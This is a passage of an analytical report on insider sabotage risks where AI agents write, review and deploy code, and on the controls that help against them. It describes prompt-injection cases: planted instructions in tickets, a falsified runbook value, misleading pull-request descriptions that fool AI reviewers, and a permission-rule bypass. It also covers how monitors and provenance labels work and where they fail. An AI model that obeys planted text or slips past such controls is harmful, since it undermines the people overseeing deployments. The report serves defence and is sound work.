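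A rough calculation shows when the 288 employees without deployment rights pose a greater risk than the 12 who have them. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is hostile, each hostile employee tries once, and those with deployment rights always succeed. The expected number of successful attacks from the 12 is then 0.012. The 288 would match that if planted text worked in about 4% of attempts, and would more than double it at 10%. Success rates in Yang and colleagues' shared-workspace tests ranged from 0% to 100%, so whether planted text works more than 4% of the time depends heavily on the model and the method.

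Low-privilege people may also find it easier to get code accepted. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source pull requests and found that when people worked with AI, those with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. Without AI, core members got faster approval and less scrutiny. The study does not establish that reviewers were careless, because these contributors may have used AI mainly for small, safe tasks, though an attacker could choose such tasks too.

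AI agents add less to the authority of a privileged administrator, who can already delete servers, alter logs and release code, than to that of someone who can only edit text. But they may make an administrator more skilled and better at concealing sabotage. Few of the insiders in CERT's study of programming techniques were programmers by job title, and an agent could help an administrator write a subtle fault in an unfamiliar language. Administrators may also control an agent's standing instructions. Someone at xAI changed Grok's answers for every user with one edit to such instructions.

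### Less human attention for each change

The best evidence on review load comes from a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

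| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review containing a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

With total volume up 3.1 times, these shares imply that the number of changes no human reviewed rose about ninefold. However, He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to receive a human review and drew about 9% more comments. Human review declined generally, not just for AI-written changes, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically.

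Other studies find similar pressure on code review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in AI developers' public repositories, a second person formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI, but less than 30% of changes from accounts that run fleets of agents. The rate for those accounts was already only about 50% in early 2024, so agents explain only part of the gap.

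An AI reviewer does not necessarily free people's time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers handled about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. Some developers also use AI to choose which changes deserve attention, including 25% of respondents in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). To get a bad edit past these developers, a saboteur might only need to keep the AI from flagging it.

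Reliance on AI output is a separate problem from workload, since even someone with plenty of time may trust a wrong answer. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) gave developers security programming tasks and told them their code would be judged on security. Many who used Copilot still did not realise that their finished code was insecure, and only two mentioned security in their requests to it. Experience may not help much. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), participants' experience did not reliably predict how secure their AI-assisted work was. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes an earlier laboratory experiment with 30 professionals, in which those who used a deliberately poisoned coding tool were more likely to write insecure code.

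### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly as output doubled. They reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is not good evidence that hidden sabotage stayed rare.

A team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem and traces it to that change. Successful sabotage goes unnoticed or isn't traced to the change that caused it. Even when colleagues find the fault, they may treat it as an ordinary bug and fix it in a later change instead of reverting the original. If people read less code, they may also notice fewer bad changes after release, so weaker review could keep the revert rate low.

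An insider's harmful changes can also be too few to stand out in the revert rate. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes a month and reverts 200 of them, or 2%. If an insider makes ten harmful changes and colleagues find and revert one, reverts rise to 201 and the rate to 2.01%. Ordinary monthly variation would easily hide the difference.

Growth in output can lower the rate of problems even as their number increases. He et al. estimate that heavier use of AI raised reverts per developer by a factor of 1.4, but all pull requests by a factor of 1.8. They also found no meaningful increase in how often developers opened bug fixes in the 7 and 14 days after AI-written changes. Those periods are too short to detect a flaw that does its damage months later. A better measure would be how many deliberately planted, harmless faults reviewers find in a trial.

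### How well reviewers find planted flaws

AI review was a poor defence in 2025. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that when Copilot reviewed code with known vulnerabilities, it frequently missed critical ones and commented mostly on style and spelling.

Other AI models flag far more code, but many of their warnings are wrong. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 repaired files. Five of the models flagged more than 95% of the vulnerable files, but they also flagged 88% to 97% of the repaired ones. Some repaired files may have contained other real defects, but when the researchers read the models' explanations for the vulnerable files, 46% to 71% described something other than the known flaw. A reviewer that flags nearly every file has a high detection rate but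 gives a developer little help in deciding which files to check.

A warning about the wrong flaw can also leave the real one in place. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, on 31 pull requests that introduced a vulnerability or left one unfixed. CodeRabbit blocked 24 but correctly identified the vulnerability in only 16. A contributor could fix the problem CodeRabbit named and resubmit the change with the vulnerability intact.

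CodeRabbit did worst when the code lacked a necessary check, such as one confirming that a user owns the record they are requesting. It blocked 9 of 14 such changes but identified the missing check in only 3. It also identified none of the seven vulnerabilities whose evidence lay outside the changed files. Both weaknesses would help an insider, who can leave out a line and knows how the rest of the system works. Chen and colleagues built a reviewer, PRGuard, which gathers related code from the repository before reviewing a change. It identified 22 of the 31 vulnerabilities, although another version of PRGuard had discovered 12 of the 31 in the first place.

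A pull request's description can matter as much as its code. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI reviewers on about 1,000 pull requests that restored old vulnerabilities under misleading descriptions. The strongest models rejected most of them. Weaker models often accepted claims they could not check from the change itself, and some rejected code under one description but approved the same code under another. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that an attacker who can rehearse on a copy of the review system has a large advantage. Hiding the description from the reviewer restored detection in every affected case, so a pipeline could reasonably include one review without it.

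Corrupted research results are even harder to find. *research sabotage in ml codebases* describes a test with nine machine-learning projects, each in an honest version and one or two versions altered to reverse or erase the main finding. AI models and people with AI help rated how likely each project was to contain sabotage. The score is the chance that an auditor rates a random altered project as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.77, and its first proposed fix was right 42% of the time. People with AI help and about two hours scored 0.68, and their first proposed fix was right 38% of the time.

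Gemini found nearly all the plain errors in code or mathematics within five guesses. Poor experimental choices were much harder to find, and the researchers consider omissions the hardest. Most auditors were too suspicious because honest projects also contain odd choices. In the test, an auditor had a 50% chance of receiving an altered project. Sabotage is presumably much rarer in a real laboratory, so most of the warnings there would be false.

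People don't reliably catch what an AI reviewer misses. In an experiment with 29 developers reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), those given a ChatGPT review kept 89% of the issues it raised. Most of those issues were valid, so keeping them does not by itself show overreliance. But the reviews helped developers find more minor problems without significantly increasing the number of serious problems they found.

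### How agents can help defenders

An imperfect AI reviewer can still be valuable if it reads changes that no person would have examined. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes a system at the software company Datadog that checks nearly 10,000 pull requests a week for malicious intent. An early version wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless changes, which would mean about 1,000 false alarms a week. After six months of work, the rate fell to 0.03%, or about three a week, few enough for a security team to investigate properly.

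Datadog, which sells a version of the system, reports a balanced accuracy of more than 93.5%, which is the average of the shares of malicious and harmless changes classified correctly. The system raises few false alarms, and the reported figure implies that it catches at least 87% of the malicious changes in its test set. The published examples are fairly conspicuous, such as disguised code that steals passwords. A missing permission check would be much harder to recognise as malicious.

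When hackerbot-claw attacked Datadog on 27 February 2026, a detection system raised an alert 33 seconds after the account opened its first malicious pull request. By then, an automated job had already tried and failed to run the attacker's command. A second pull request 18 minutes later succeeded and let the attacker add a harmless commit on a new branch. The job had permission to change code, but company-wide rules, not the alert, contained the attack. They required a pull request for any change to the main version and barred automated jobs from approving one. The fast alert helped the security team investigate, and GitHub's audit logs let them establish what the attacker had done.

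The account also planted instructions in two tickets, aimed at an agent that assigns incoming issues to teams. The agent, running Claude, recognised both attempts and refused. Such refusals help but are not guaranteed. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimates that an attacker has a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, and a 58.4% chance in ten attempts against the smaller Haiku 4.5.

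Agents can also leave a fuller record than people do. If a company keeps the logs, it can see which pages an agent read just before a bad release and which commands it then ran. It usually has no record of what a human engineer read or believed. Each attempt to manipulate an agent can add to this record, so repeated attempts are a serious risk for an employee acting under their own name. But logs deter people only if someone reviews them. The FBI failed to review Robert Hanssen's searches.

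## Which access and change controls still work with AI agents?

Hard limits on what an account can do still work when an agent uses the account, as Datadog's company-wide rules did against hackerbot-claw. Controls that depend on knowing who made a decision work less well. Their designers assumed that the person named on an account chose its actions, but an agent's action may reflect a choice by its user, another employee or whoever last edited a wiki page the agent read.

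### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access that its task requires. An agent without access to the release keys cannot leak them, whatever text it reads. But permissions limit which actions an account may take, not on whose behalf it takes them. An agent can therefore still become a confused deputy, using its own access to do something for a person who lacks that access.

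The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which security agencies from five countries wrote together, describes an example of a malicious insider. A company gives an agent write access to its devices' file systems so the agent can install patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its own permissions allow it, and the employee doesn't need to hide any text or write any code.

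Narrower permissions would have prevented this, since a patching agent has no need to delete logs. They help less when the task itself is dangerous, because a deployment agent must be able to deploy. For such cases, Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes checking everyone in the chain of delegation. If an employee h asks a planning agent p, which passes the work to a second agent e, then:

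authority of the request = C(h) ∩ C(p) ∩ C(e)

where C(x) is the set of actions that x may take. The log deletion now fails because the employee had no right to delete logs, even if both agents did. Tallam argues that ordinary access-control software typically checks only the most recent caller, which here would be agent e. Tallam has tested the core of the design but not on a benchmark with live agents.

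This check stops an unauthorised person from making a request, but that person can still influence someone else's. If an engineer asks for a release and the agent reads a false runbook, the release goes ahead because the engineer and both agents have the right to deploy. The check doesn't cover the runbook's author, because the author never delegated anything.

Agents can also exceed their listed permissions by using keys they find. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, a summary of advice from NVIDIA's AI security testers, recommends starting each agent in an isolated environment with almost no credentials and supplying short-lived ones for each task. It also recommends enforcing the limits through the operating system rather than the agent's own software. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes such software failing in March 2026, when a fault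 in Claude Code caused its permission rules to check only the first of several commands joined together, so a forbidden command could follow a permitted one.

### One person on both sides of an approval

Separation of duties usually means that someone other than the author must approve each change. Software can enforce this rule by comparing account names, which worked when each account belonged to one person.

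Suppose an employee asks a coding agent to add a data-export feature and leave out the permission check. The agent writes the code and opens a pull request from its own account, and the employee approves it. The software allows the merge because the author and reviewer are different accounts, even though the same person decided what the code should do and judged whether it was acceptable.

A two-person rule loses most of its value when an AI agent counts as the author of a change. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is hostile, independently of the others. About one ten-person team in 100 would have at least one hostile member, but only about one in 22,000 would have two or more. A rule that really requires two people therefore forces a lone saboteur to recruit an accomplice or deceive a colleague, while a saboteur who can use an agent as the nominal author needs to do neither.

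A company can repair the rule by treating everyone who prompted the agent for a change as an author of that change and requiring approval from someone else. This fits Kerner's survey, in which engineers were far more likely to hold the requester responsible than the approver. The pipeline then has to record who started each agent session, including sessions that one agent starts for another. Otherwise, an employee could have one agent write a ticket, let a second agent implement it, and approve the result while appearing uninvolved.

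The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend dividing work between agents, with separate roles for reading, coordinating and acting. An agent that reads strangers' text then cannot act on it directly. They suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. But approval by several agents is not equivalent to approval by a second person, because the same employee may be able to prompt all of them, and agents built on one model may have the same blind spots.

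### Change control for text that agents follow

Change control means that an organisation records and reviews each change to a production system and can undo it. Companies apply it mainly to code and server settings. With agents, an edit to a wiki page, guidance file, system prompt or stored memory can change what a system does while the code stays the same.

The obvious remedy is to apply the same process to any text that agents follow. Dartmouth recommends that agents be unable to edit guidance files and tool configurations, even if a user would approve the change, so that people have to make any changes directly. This matters because a harmful configuration file in a shared repository affects every developer who copies the project.

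A company could keep its runbook on an open wiki but have the release agent read only the latest version approved by someone with deployment rights. Corrections would then take longer to reach the agent, and an outdated runbook can also cause a failed release. The company could reduce these delays by requiring approval only for changes to settings and commands, not explanations.

Dartmouth advises against letting one human approval cover later uses of the same action, because an attacker could exploit the permission long after the legitimate use. But developers who have to approve every action start clicking without reading. Human approval works best for a small number of unusual actions, so the software needs a good way to choose which ones to show.

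### Signed builds and independent recomputation

A signed build comes with a cryptographic record of which build system and source code produced a file. This record lets users detect a file that someone altered after the build, or published from another machine with a stolen key, as happened at Cline. The signature does not show that the source code was harmless. A signature on the compromised Amazon Q release would have been valid, because Amazon's own release process included the attacker's code.

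This limitation matters more with agents because the code they write depends on text that a build record normally omits. A fuller record would list the agent, the model, the person who started the session and the version of each page the agent read. Signing keys should also stay in a job that agents cannot influence, even indirectly through shared files such as Cline's cache.

Independent recomputation means producing a result again by a separate route and comparing the two results. For a build, a second machine compiles the same source code, and any unexplained difference needs investigation. This could have exposed the attack on XZ Utils, because a build from the public repository would have lacked the backdoor.

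The method assumes that the same input gives the same output. Compilers can meet this condition, but agents generally don't, even with identical prompts. A company therefore can't check an agent's code by repeating the request and comparing the text. It can instead have another person build the program from the original requirements, with a different model and without consulting the same runbook, and then compare the two programs' outputs on the same inputs. This roughly doubles the work, so it makes sense mainly for code such as permission checks and important calculations.

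### How provenance labels work

None of these controls stops an agent from relying on a false statement in a page it is allowed to read. Provenance tracking addresses this by labelling text with its source, carrying the labels over to everything derived from it, and checking them before any high-impact action. Engineers have long used the technique in ordinary programs, where it is called information-flow control. It does not depend on recognising suspicious wording. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, states that unsafe behaviour "can arise from influence, not content alone".

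Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft. In its simplest form, each piece of data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture is untrusted. A more informative label lists everyone who could have written the data. If W(x) is the set of possible writers of x, and R(x) the set of people allowed to read it, then for anything derived from x and y:

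W = W(x) ∪ W(y)

R = R(x) ∩ R(y)

When an agent combines sources, the result's possible writers include everyone who could have written any of them, but its permitted readers are only those allowed to read all of them. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with two emails, one that Alex and Priya may read and another that Alex and Marco may read. An agent that has read both may not automatically send its reply to Marco, because only Alex may read both emails.

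Nobody can reliably tell which words in a model's context influenced its output, so FIDES gives each output the combined label of everything in the context. If an agent reads one untrusted page, all its later decisions become untrusted, and the rules block most of its useful actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term "label explosion" for the extreme case, in which every item is labelled as coming from everywhere.

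CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, avoids this by using two models and writing the plan before reading any outside text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and calls the tools.
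3. When the plan needs a fact from an untrusted document, such as an email address, the interpreter passes the document to a quarantined model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, with a label recording its source and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the security rules and either allows or blocks the call.

An instruction hidden in the document can change the answer in step 3, but it cannot add a step to the plan. The label check then limits the effects of a false answer.

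FIDES is more flexible. Its main model plans as it goes, while untrusted results stay hidden in variables. The model can open a variable, but doing so makes its context untrusted. It can also have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about the hidden text. A rule may let a high-impact action depend on that answer, because a single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction.

Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any of it runs. Their software converts the plan into a diagram of possible states and tests rules on every path through it. One of their rules is that an agent may disconnect a computer from the network only with the incident team's approval. A company could write a similar rule for releases:

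Always(deploy ⇒ approved)

If any path through a plan leads to a deployment without approval, the software rejects the plan and shows that path to the privileged model, which can then add the missing step. The method simplifies loops, so it also rejects some safe plans.

### A wiki page and a deployment request

Consider again the runbook that 300 people can edit at a company where 12 people may deploy software. Someone has changed the minimum number of servers that must stay up during a release from 20 to 2. An engineer who is one of the 12 asks an agent to release version 4.2 according to the runbook. The agent prepares a deployment command with these labels:

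| Part of the command | Source | Possible writers | All among the 12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to deploy | Engineer's request | The engineer | Yes |
| Version 4.2 | Engineer's request | The engineer | Yes |
| Keep at least 2 servers up | Runbook | 300 editors | No |

The company's rule is that a value can control a deployment only if no one outside the 12 people allowed to deploy could have written it. Someone outside that group could have written the server number, so the software stops the command. It can then show the engineer the previous value and who changed it, and ask them to confirm the value 2.

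This works only if the software labels each part of the command separately. If the main model had read the runbook directly, all three parts would carry the label of the 300 editors, and the software would block every release that used the runbook. The company would probably soon turn off the check.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes PACT, a system that checks each part of a command according to its role. For example, a web page may supply the text of an email but not its recipient. Similarly, in a deployment, the wiki could supply the release notes but not the number of servers.

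The exception for yes-or-no answers would be dangerous here because it protects reasonably well against planted instructions but not against planted false facts. Suppose the agent asks a quarantined model whether the runbook allows it to take most of the servers down at once. Because of the false page, the model answers "yes", which cannot contain a hidden instruction but is enough to bring down the site.

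Asking a person for approval can also fail. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a user can endorse untrusted text, and the software then treats it as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But an engineer who endorses a long runbook after a quick look also approves the 2 in it. Asking about that one number would be safer but would interrupt the engineer more often.

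The company could reduce interruptions by labelling each line with the person who last edited it, instead of everyone who could have edited it. Lines written by the 12 would then pass automatically. But if one of the 12 reformatted the page, the wiki might record that person as the last editor of the false line.

### What labels cost in usefulness

Most measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while reading text that may contain planted instructions. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding untrusted text in variables reduced this to 21, and also enforcing the security rules reduced it to zero.

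Without attacks, however, the average share of tasks completed across the four kinds of work fell from 84% to 50%. Some tasks failed because the model mishandled variables, and a stronger model did better. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks consist of reading a file and following its instructions, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted. An agent that follows a runbook has the same problem, so the company needs an approved version of the runbook.

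CaMeL is also secure but restrictive. Two later papers, *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026), report similar results for it, although both compare it with their own systems and may not use as good a configuration as its designers would. CaMeL is restrictive partly because it plans in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the privileged model must know the format of each tool's output before seeing any, so someone has to describe those formats.

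Newer systems try to recover some of the lost usefulness. *PROVISO* (2026) trains a controller to choose between actions using information about their sources, and *ATrust* (2026) gradually expands the information an agent may act on. The results below come from different models and set-ups, so small differences between rows mean little.

| System | Source | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
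|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, rules enforced | Costa and colleagues | 0 | 50% without attacks |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% without attacks, 31% under attack |
| CaMeL | *Kairos* | 0.2% to 0.4% | 37% to 41% under attack |
| PACT, three strongest models | Fan and colleagues | 0 | 38% to 46% |
| PROVISO | *PROVISO* | 7 of 2,516 | 88% without attacks |
| ATrust | *ATrust* | 0.18% to 4.48% | More than an undefended agent under attack in 8 of 10 settings |

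Systems that accept a small failure rate can be much more useful. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports blocking 94.3% of attacks with a utility score of 95.1%, while CaMeL blocks 99.3% with a utility score of 31.0%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often an attacker can try. An insider who can quietly edit a page every week could make ten attempts, and if each had an independent 5.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 44% of the time.

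Standard tests may also no longer be very informative about recent models. Zhou and colleagues found that Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks in the messaging tasks, even with the rules switched off. To test the worst case, they then forced any model that read a planted instruction to follow it. Without rules, their system, ELBA, resisted between 425 and 621 of 735 attacks, depending on the model. With rules it resisted all 735, but the number of tasks that Opus 4.7 completed under attack fell from 523 to 351. This is better evidence for labels than the standard test, because the rules stopped the attacks even when the model followed the planted instructions.

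The labels can be wrong. On 20 real tools, Fan and colleagues' software correctly identified a value's source only 77.4% of the time and its role 87.1%. It treats uncertain cases as untrusted, so many of these errors should block legitimate work instead of letting attacks through. FIDES's confidentiality guarantee also doesn't cover what an observer can learn from an agent's choices. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that such leaks can be efficient. For instance, the order of an agent's tool calls could reveal part of a secret that the agent never sends.

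Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing agents by completed tasks understates the benefit of labels. Many agents without labels ask a person before each significant action, while an agent with labels needs to ask only when an action breaks a rule. On AgentDojo, a basic label system reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks. An agent that knew the rules and planned around them reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with earlier label systems. These figures are based on the assumption that people approve every request when there is no attack. They don't measure how carefully people would read the remaining requests.

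Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was part of the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit developers use to build agents. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental support for FIDES in Copilot's command-line agent, but the support does not yet cover all tools.

### When a trusted author writes something false

A label records where a statement came from, so checking the label doesn't establish whether the statement is true. If one of the 12 authorised engineers changes the 20 to a 2, the number is correctly labelled as coming from an acceptable source, so the deployment passes every check and the site fails.

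CaMeL and FIDES treat the user as trusted, so they offer little protection against an insider who types a harmful request. Costa and colleagues note that a line planted in an email could make a quarantined model return an empty summary without breaking any rule about actions. PACT does not cover harmful text in places where outside text is allowed.

"Trusted" may include far more than 12 people. Microsoft's and GitHub's labels treat everything in a private repository as trusted, so they share the weakness of GitHub's integrity filter against insiders. This conflicts with the main principle of NIST's zero-trust guidance, that nobody should be trusted just for being inside an organisation's network. To protect against insiders, labels need to identify the possible writers, or at least distinguish people who may approve a release from people who may only comment on one.

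People can also remove labels by accident. An engineer might read the altered runbook and type the 2 into the request. The software would then record the engineer as the source of the number.

Other controls have to catch false statements from trusted people. The company could require a second authorised engineer to approve changes to the runbook's settings. The deployment tool could reject any minimum below 10, whoever wrote it. The agent could also update one server at a time and stop if errors rise. None of these controls depends on knowing whether the wrong number was a mistake. If a release does fail, the label helps investigators find the account that made the edit, but it may not show who was using the account or why they made the change.

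### Official guidance and AI developers' own insiders

In joint guidance on AI agents published on 1 May, CISA (2026) and its partners in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to give each agent its own identity, avoid broad access, and manage agents within their existing security programmes. They refer readers to NIST's zero-trust guidance for broader principles. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that controls may include live monitoring and a way to halt an agent.

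The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many software companies are evidently not following it, given how many pull requests agents now open. The advice is still a useful standard for judging individual tasks. A company that lets an agent deploy software, for example, should be able to explain why a bad deployment would do little harm or why its other controls would contain the harm.

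Insiders are a particular concern for AI developers because an employee could steal a model or corrupt the training of the next one. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, reviewed what developers had disclosed by April. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope for ASL-3", one of its security standards, because defending against them would take more investment than it had yet made. Delaney and colleagues' example of such an insider is an employee working with a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI's safety framework states that safeguards need to withstand malicious actors both inside and outside the company, but stating this goal does not show that they do.

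Legal requirements are also fairly general. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits companies that sign it to protect against insider threats, including sabotage by models. Laws in California and New York require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but Delaney and colleagues note that neither sets a minimum standard for those plans.

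They recommend that developers report how many people have each level of access, how the company monitors them, and what happened in any security breach. They would give most of this information to regulators in confidence, since a detailed account of the defences could help a malicious employee. This is sensible, but customers and outside researchers would then have to rely on regulators to judge whether the defences are adequate.

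## Can monitoring find the person behind an agent's action?

Access controls cannot stop a trusted person from making a harmful edit, so many organisations also monitor what their people do. Monitoring is a poor way to pick a hostile employee out of a workforce. It works better when investigators trace a known bad action back to its source, but if an AI agent took the action, they may be able to trace it only to the agent's account unless someone has kept records that link the action to a person.

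### How software learns what is normal

Insider monitoring starts with logs of activity such as logins, file access, email and web requests. Software models normal behaviour from these logs and gives unusual activity a high score. The simplest systems count events, and might raise an alert when someone downloads far more files than usual. These systems miss an employee who opens a single valuable document.

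Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, describe a system that Google has used since 2018 to judge single events. It describes each employee through the people they work with, such as those they meet, those whose code they review and those who share their manager. It describes each document, database table or internal website through the people who have recently used it. Neural networks turn the two descriptions into lists of numbers, c for the employee and a for the resource, each scaled to length 1. The anomaly score is:

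score = 1 − a · c

The score is close to 0 when the employee resembles the resource's usual users and close to 1 when they have little in common. An engineer who opens a plan that only an unrelated hardware team reads gets a high score, even if she has permission to open it.

Google had few recorded attacks to learn from, so the researchers created artificial mismatches by pairing employees with resources that other people had used. They trained the networks to distinguish these from real pairs. The method depends on nearly all past activity being innocent. When the researchers added attacks to the training data and labelled them as normal, the system could still detect them with up to four copies of each, but did worse than chance with 256 or more.

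In a field test, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their usual work. Monitoring software ranked people each day by their activity over the past week. If analysts had audited the ten highest-ranked people each day, and recognised every attacker they audited, they would have caught three or four of the 15. This would have taken about 140 audits, nearly all of innocent people.

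That is a good result in a company with more than 100,000 employees, but the volunteers only snooped and didn't alter anything. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade cannot detect harmful actions that look the same as a person's everyday work. An engineer who changes a number in her own team's runbook would probably get a very low score.

### Why detectors do better on synthetic data

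Many published detectors appear more accurate than Facade because researchers tested them on artificial data. Companies rarely share real logs, and *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) reports that no comprehensive real-world dataset is public. Most researchers use CERT's synthetic datasets, which simulate employees' logins, emails, web browsing, and use of files and portable drives. *Anomaly Detection for Scenario-based Insider Activities using CGAN Augmented Data* (2021) uses a common version with 1,000 users over 500 days. Seventy of these users are malicious insiders, and the sabotage scenario has the fewest users and the least data.

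*Chimera* (2025) tested four detectors on CERT's data and on richer logs from a new simulation, in which AI agents played the employees of a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution. Detectors were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct. They scored 0.91 to 0.96 on CERT's data but only 0.69 to 0.82 on the new logs.

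Detectors trained on CERT's data did much worse on the new logs. Three of the four flagged every test case and were right 30% of the time, which means that 30% of the cases were attacks. The proportion is far lower at any ordinary company, so even the better scores are a poor guide to how many false alarms a company should expect.

The gap exists mainly because CERT's innocent activity is too predictable. The simulation draws it at random from assumed patterns, while real employees change projects, help other teams and look things up out of curiosity. An attack therefore stands out more in the synthetic data than it would in a real workplace. Five security experts rated samples of CERT's data an average of 1.78 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.20 for the new logs. They objected mainly to the text, much of which is meaningless.

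The data also omits most of the engineering pipeline. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) notes that CERT's logs contain no chat threads, tickets, pull request descriptions or wiki pages. A high score on this data is no evidence that a detector would flag a harmful edit in any of those places.

### Why most of the people flagged are innocent

Detection software runs into the same base-rate problem as lists of worrying behaviour. Suppose that 5 of a company's 10,000 employees are malicious. A test catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

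5 × 0.90 = 4.5 malicious people flagged

9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100 innocent people flagged

Only about 4% of those flagged are guilty. Catching all five guilty people would barely raise that share, since it would add only half a person on average to the guilty people flagged. For half of those flagged to be guilty, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.045%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to computer intrusions and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance.

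Repeating the test makes the problem worse. If the company ran it every month, and false alarms were independent from month to month, it would flag more than 1,100 innocent people at least once in a year.

The same test can be far more useful once there is a specific event to investigate. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) compares two groups of 10,000 people taking a lie detector test that it assumes is more accurate than real ones. In a workforce with 10 spies, 95% to 99.5% of those who failed would be innocent. In a group of criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 83% to 98% of those who failed would be guilty.

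An investigator can narrow the group in the same way by starting from a harmful release. Suppose the cause is an edit to a page that only 20 people can change, and one of them is malicious. The chance that a person flagged by the test is malicious would rise from about 4% across the company to about 83% within this group. This assumes that the test still catches 90% of malicious people, which is doubtful if editing the page was part of the culprit's job.

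### Disputes, departures and colleagues' reports

Employers can also monitor people more closely when the risk is higher, for example after a workplace dispute. In *Four Insider IT Sabotage Mitigation Patterns and an Initial Effectiveness Analysis*, Flynn, Clark and colleagues (2013) examined 46 of CERT's sabotage cases. Among those with enough information, 57% of the attacks began within 60 days before or after the person lost their job or gave notice. Fifteen attacks began after the person's employment ended, eight began on the day it ended, and only five began before then.

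This evidence supports extra checks when someone leaves, but not after every argument, because the analysis counted only dismissals and resignations. It also had no comparison group of people who left without attacking anyone. Flynn and colleagues illustrate the problem with earlier CERT research, in which 30% of saboteurs had previously been arrested. Since 30% of all US adults have been arrested by the age of 23, that figure doesn't show that saboteurs were unusually likely to have an arrest record. Band and colleagues had called for better base-rate data in 2006, but this 2013 analysis had none.

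Since most of the attacks began on or after the last day of employment, closing accounts promptly would probably prevent more harm than monitoring employees before they leave. A company that uses AI agents also needs to end the departing employee's agent sessions, cancel their scheduled tasks and replace any keys those tasks used. It should also check their recent edits to pages that agents read, because false information stays on a page after its author's account is closed.

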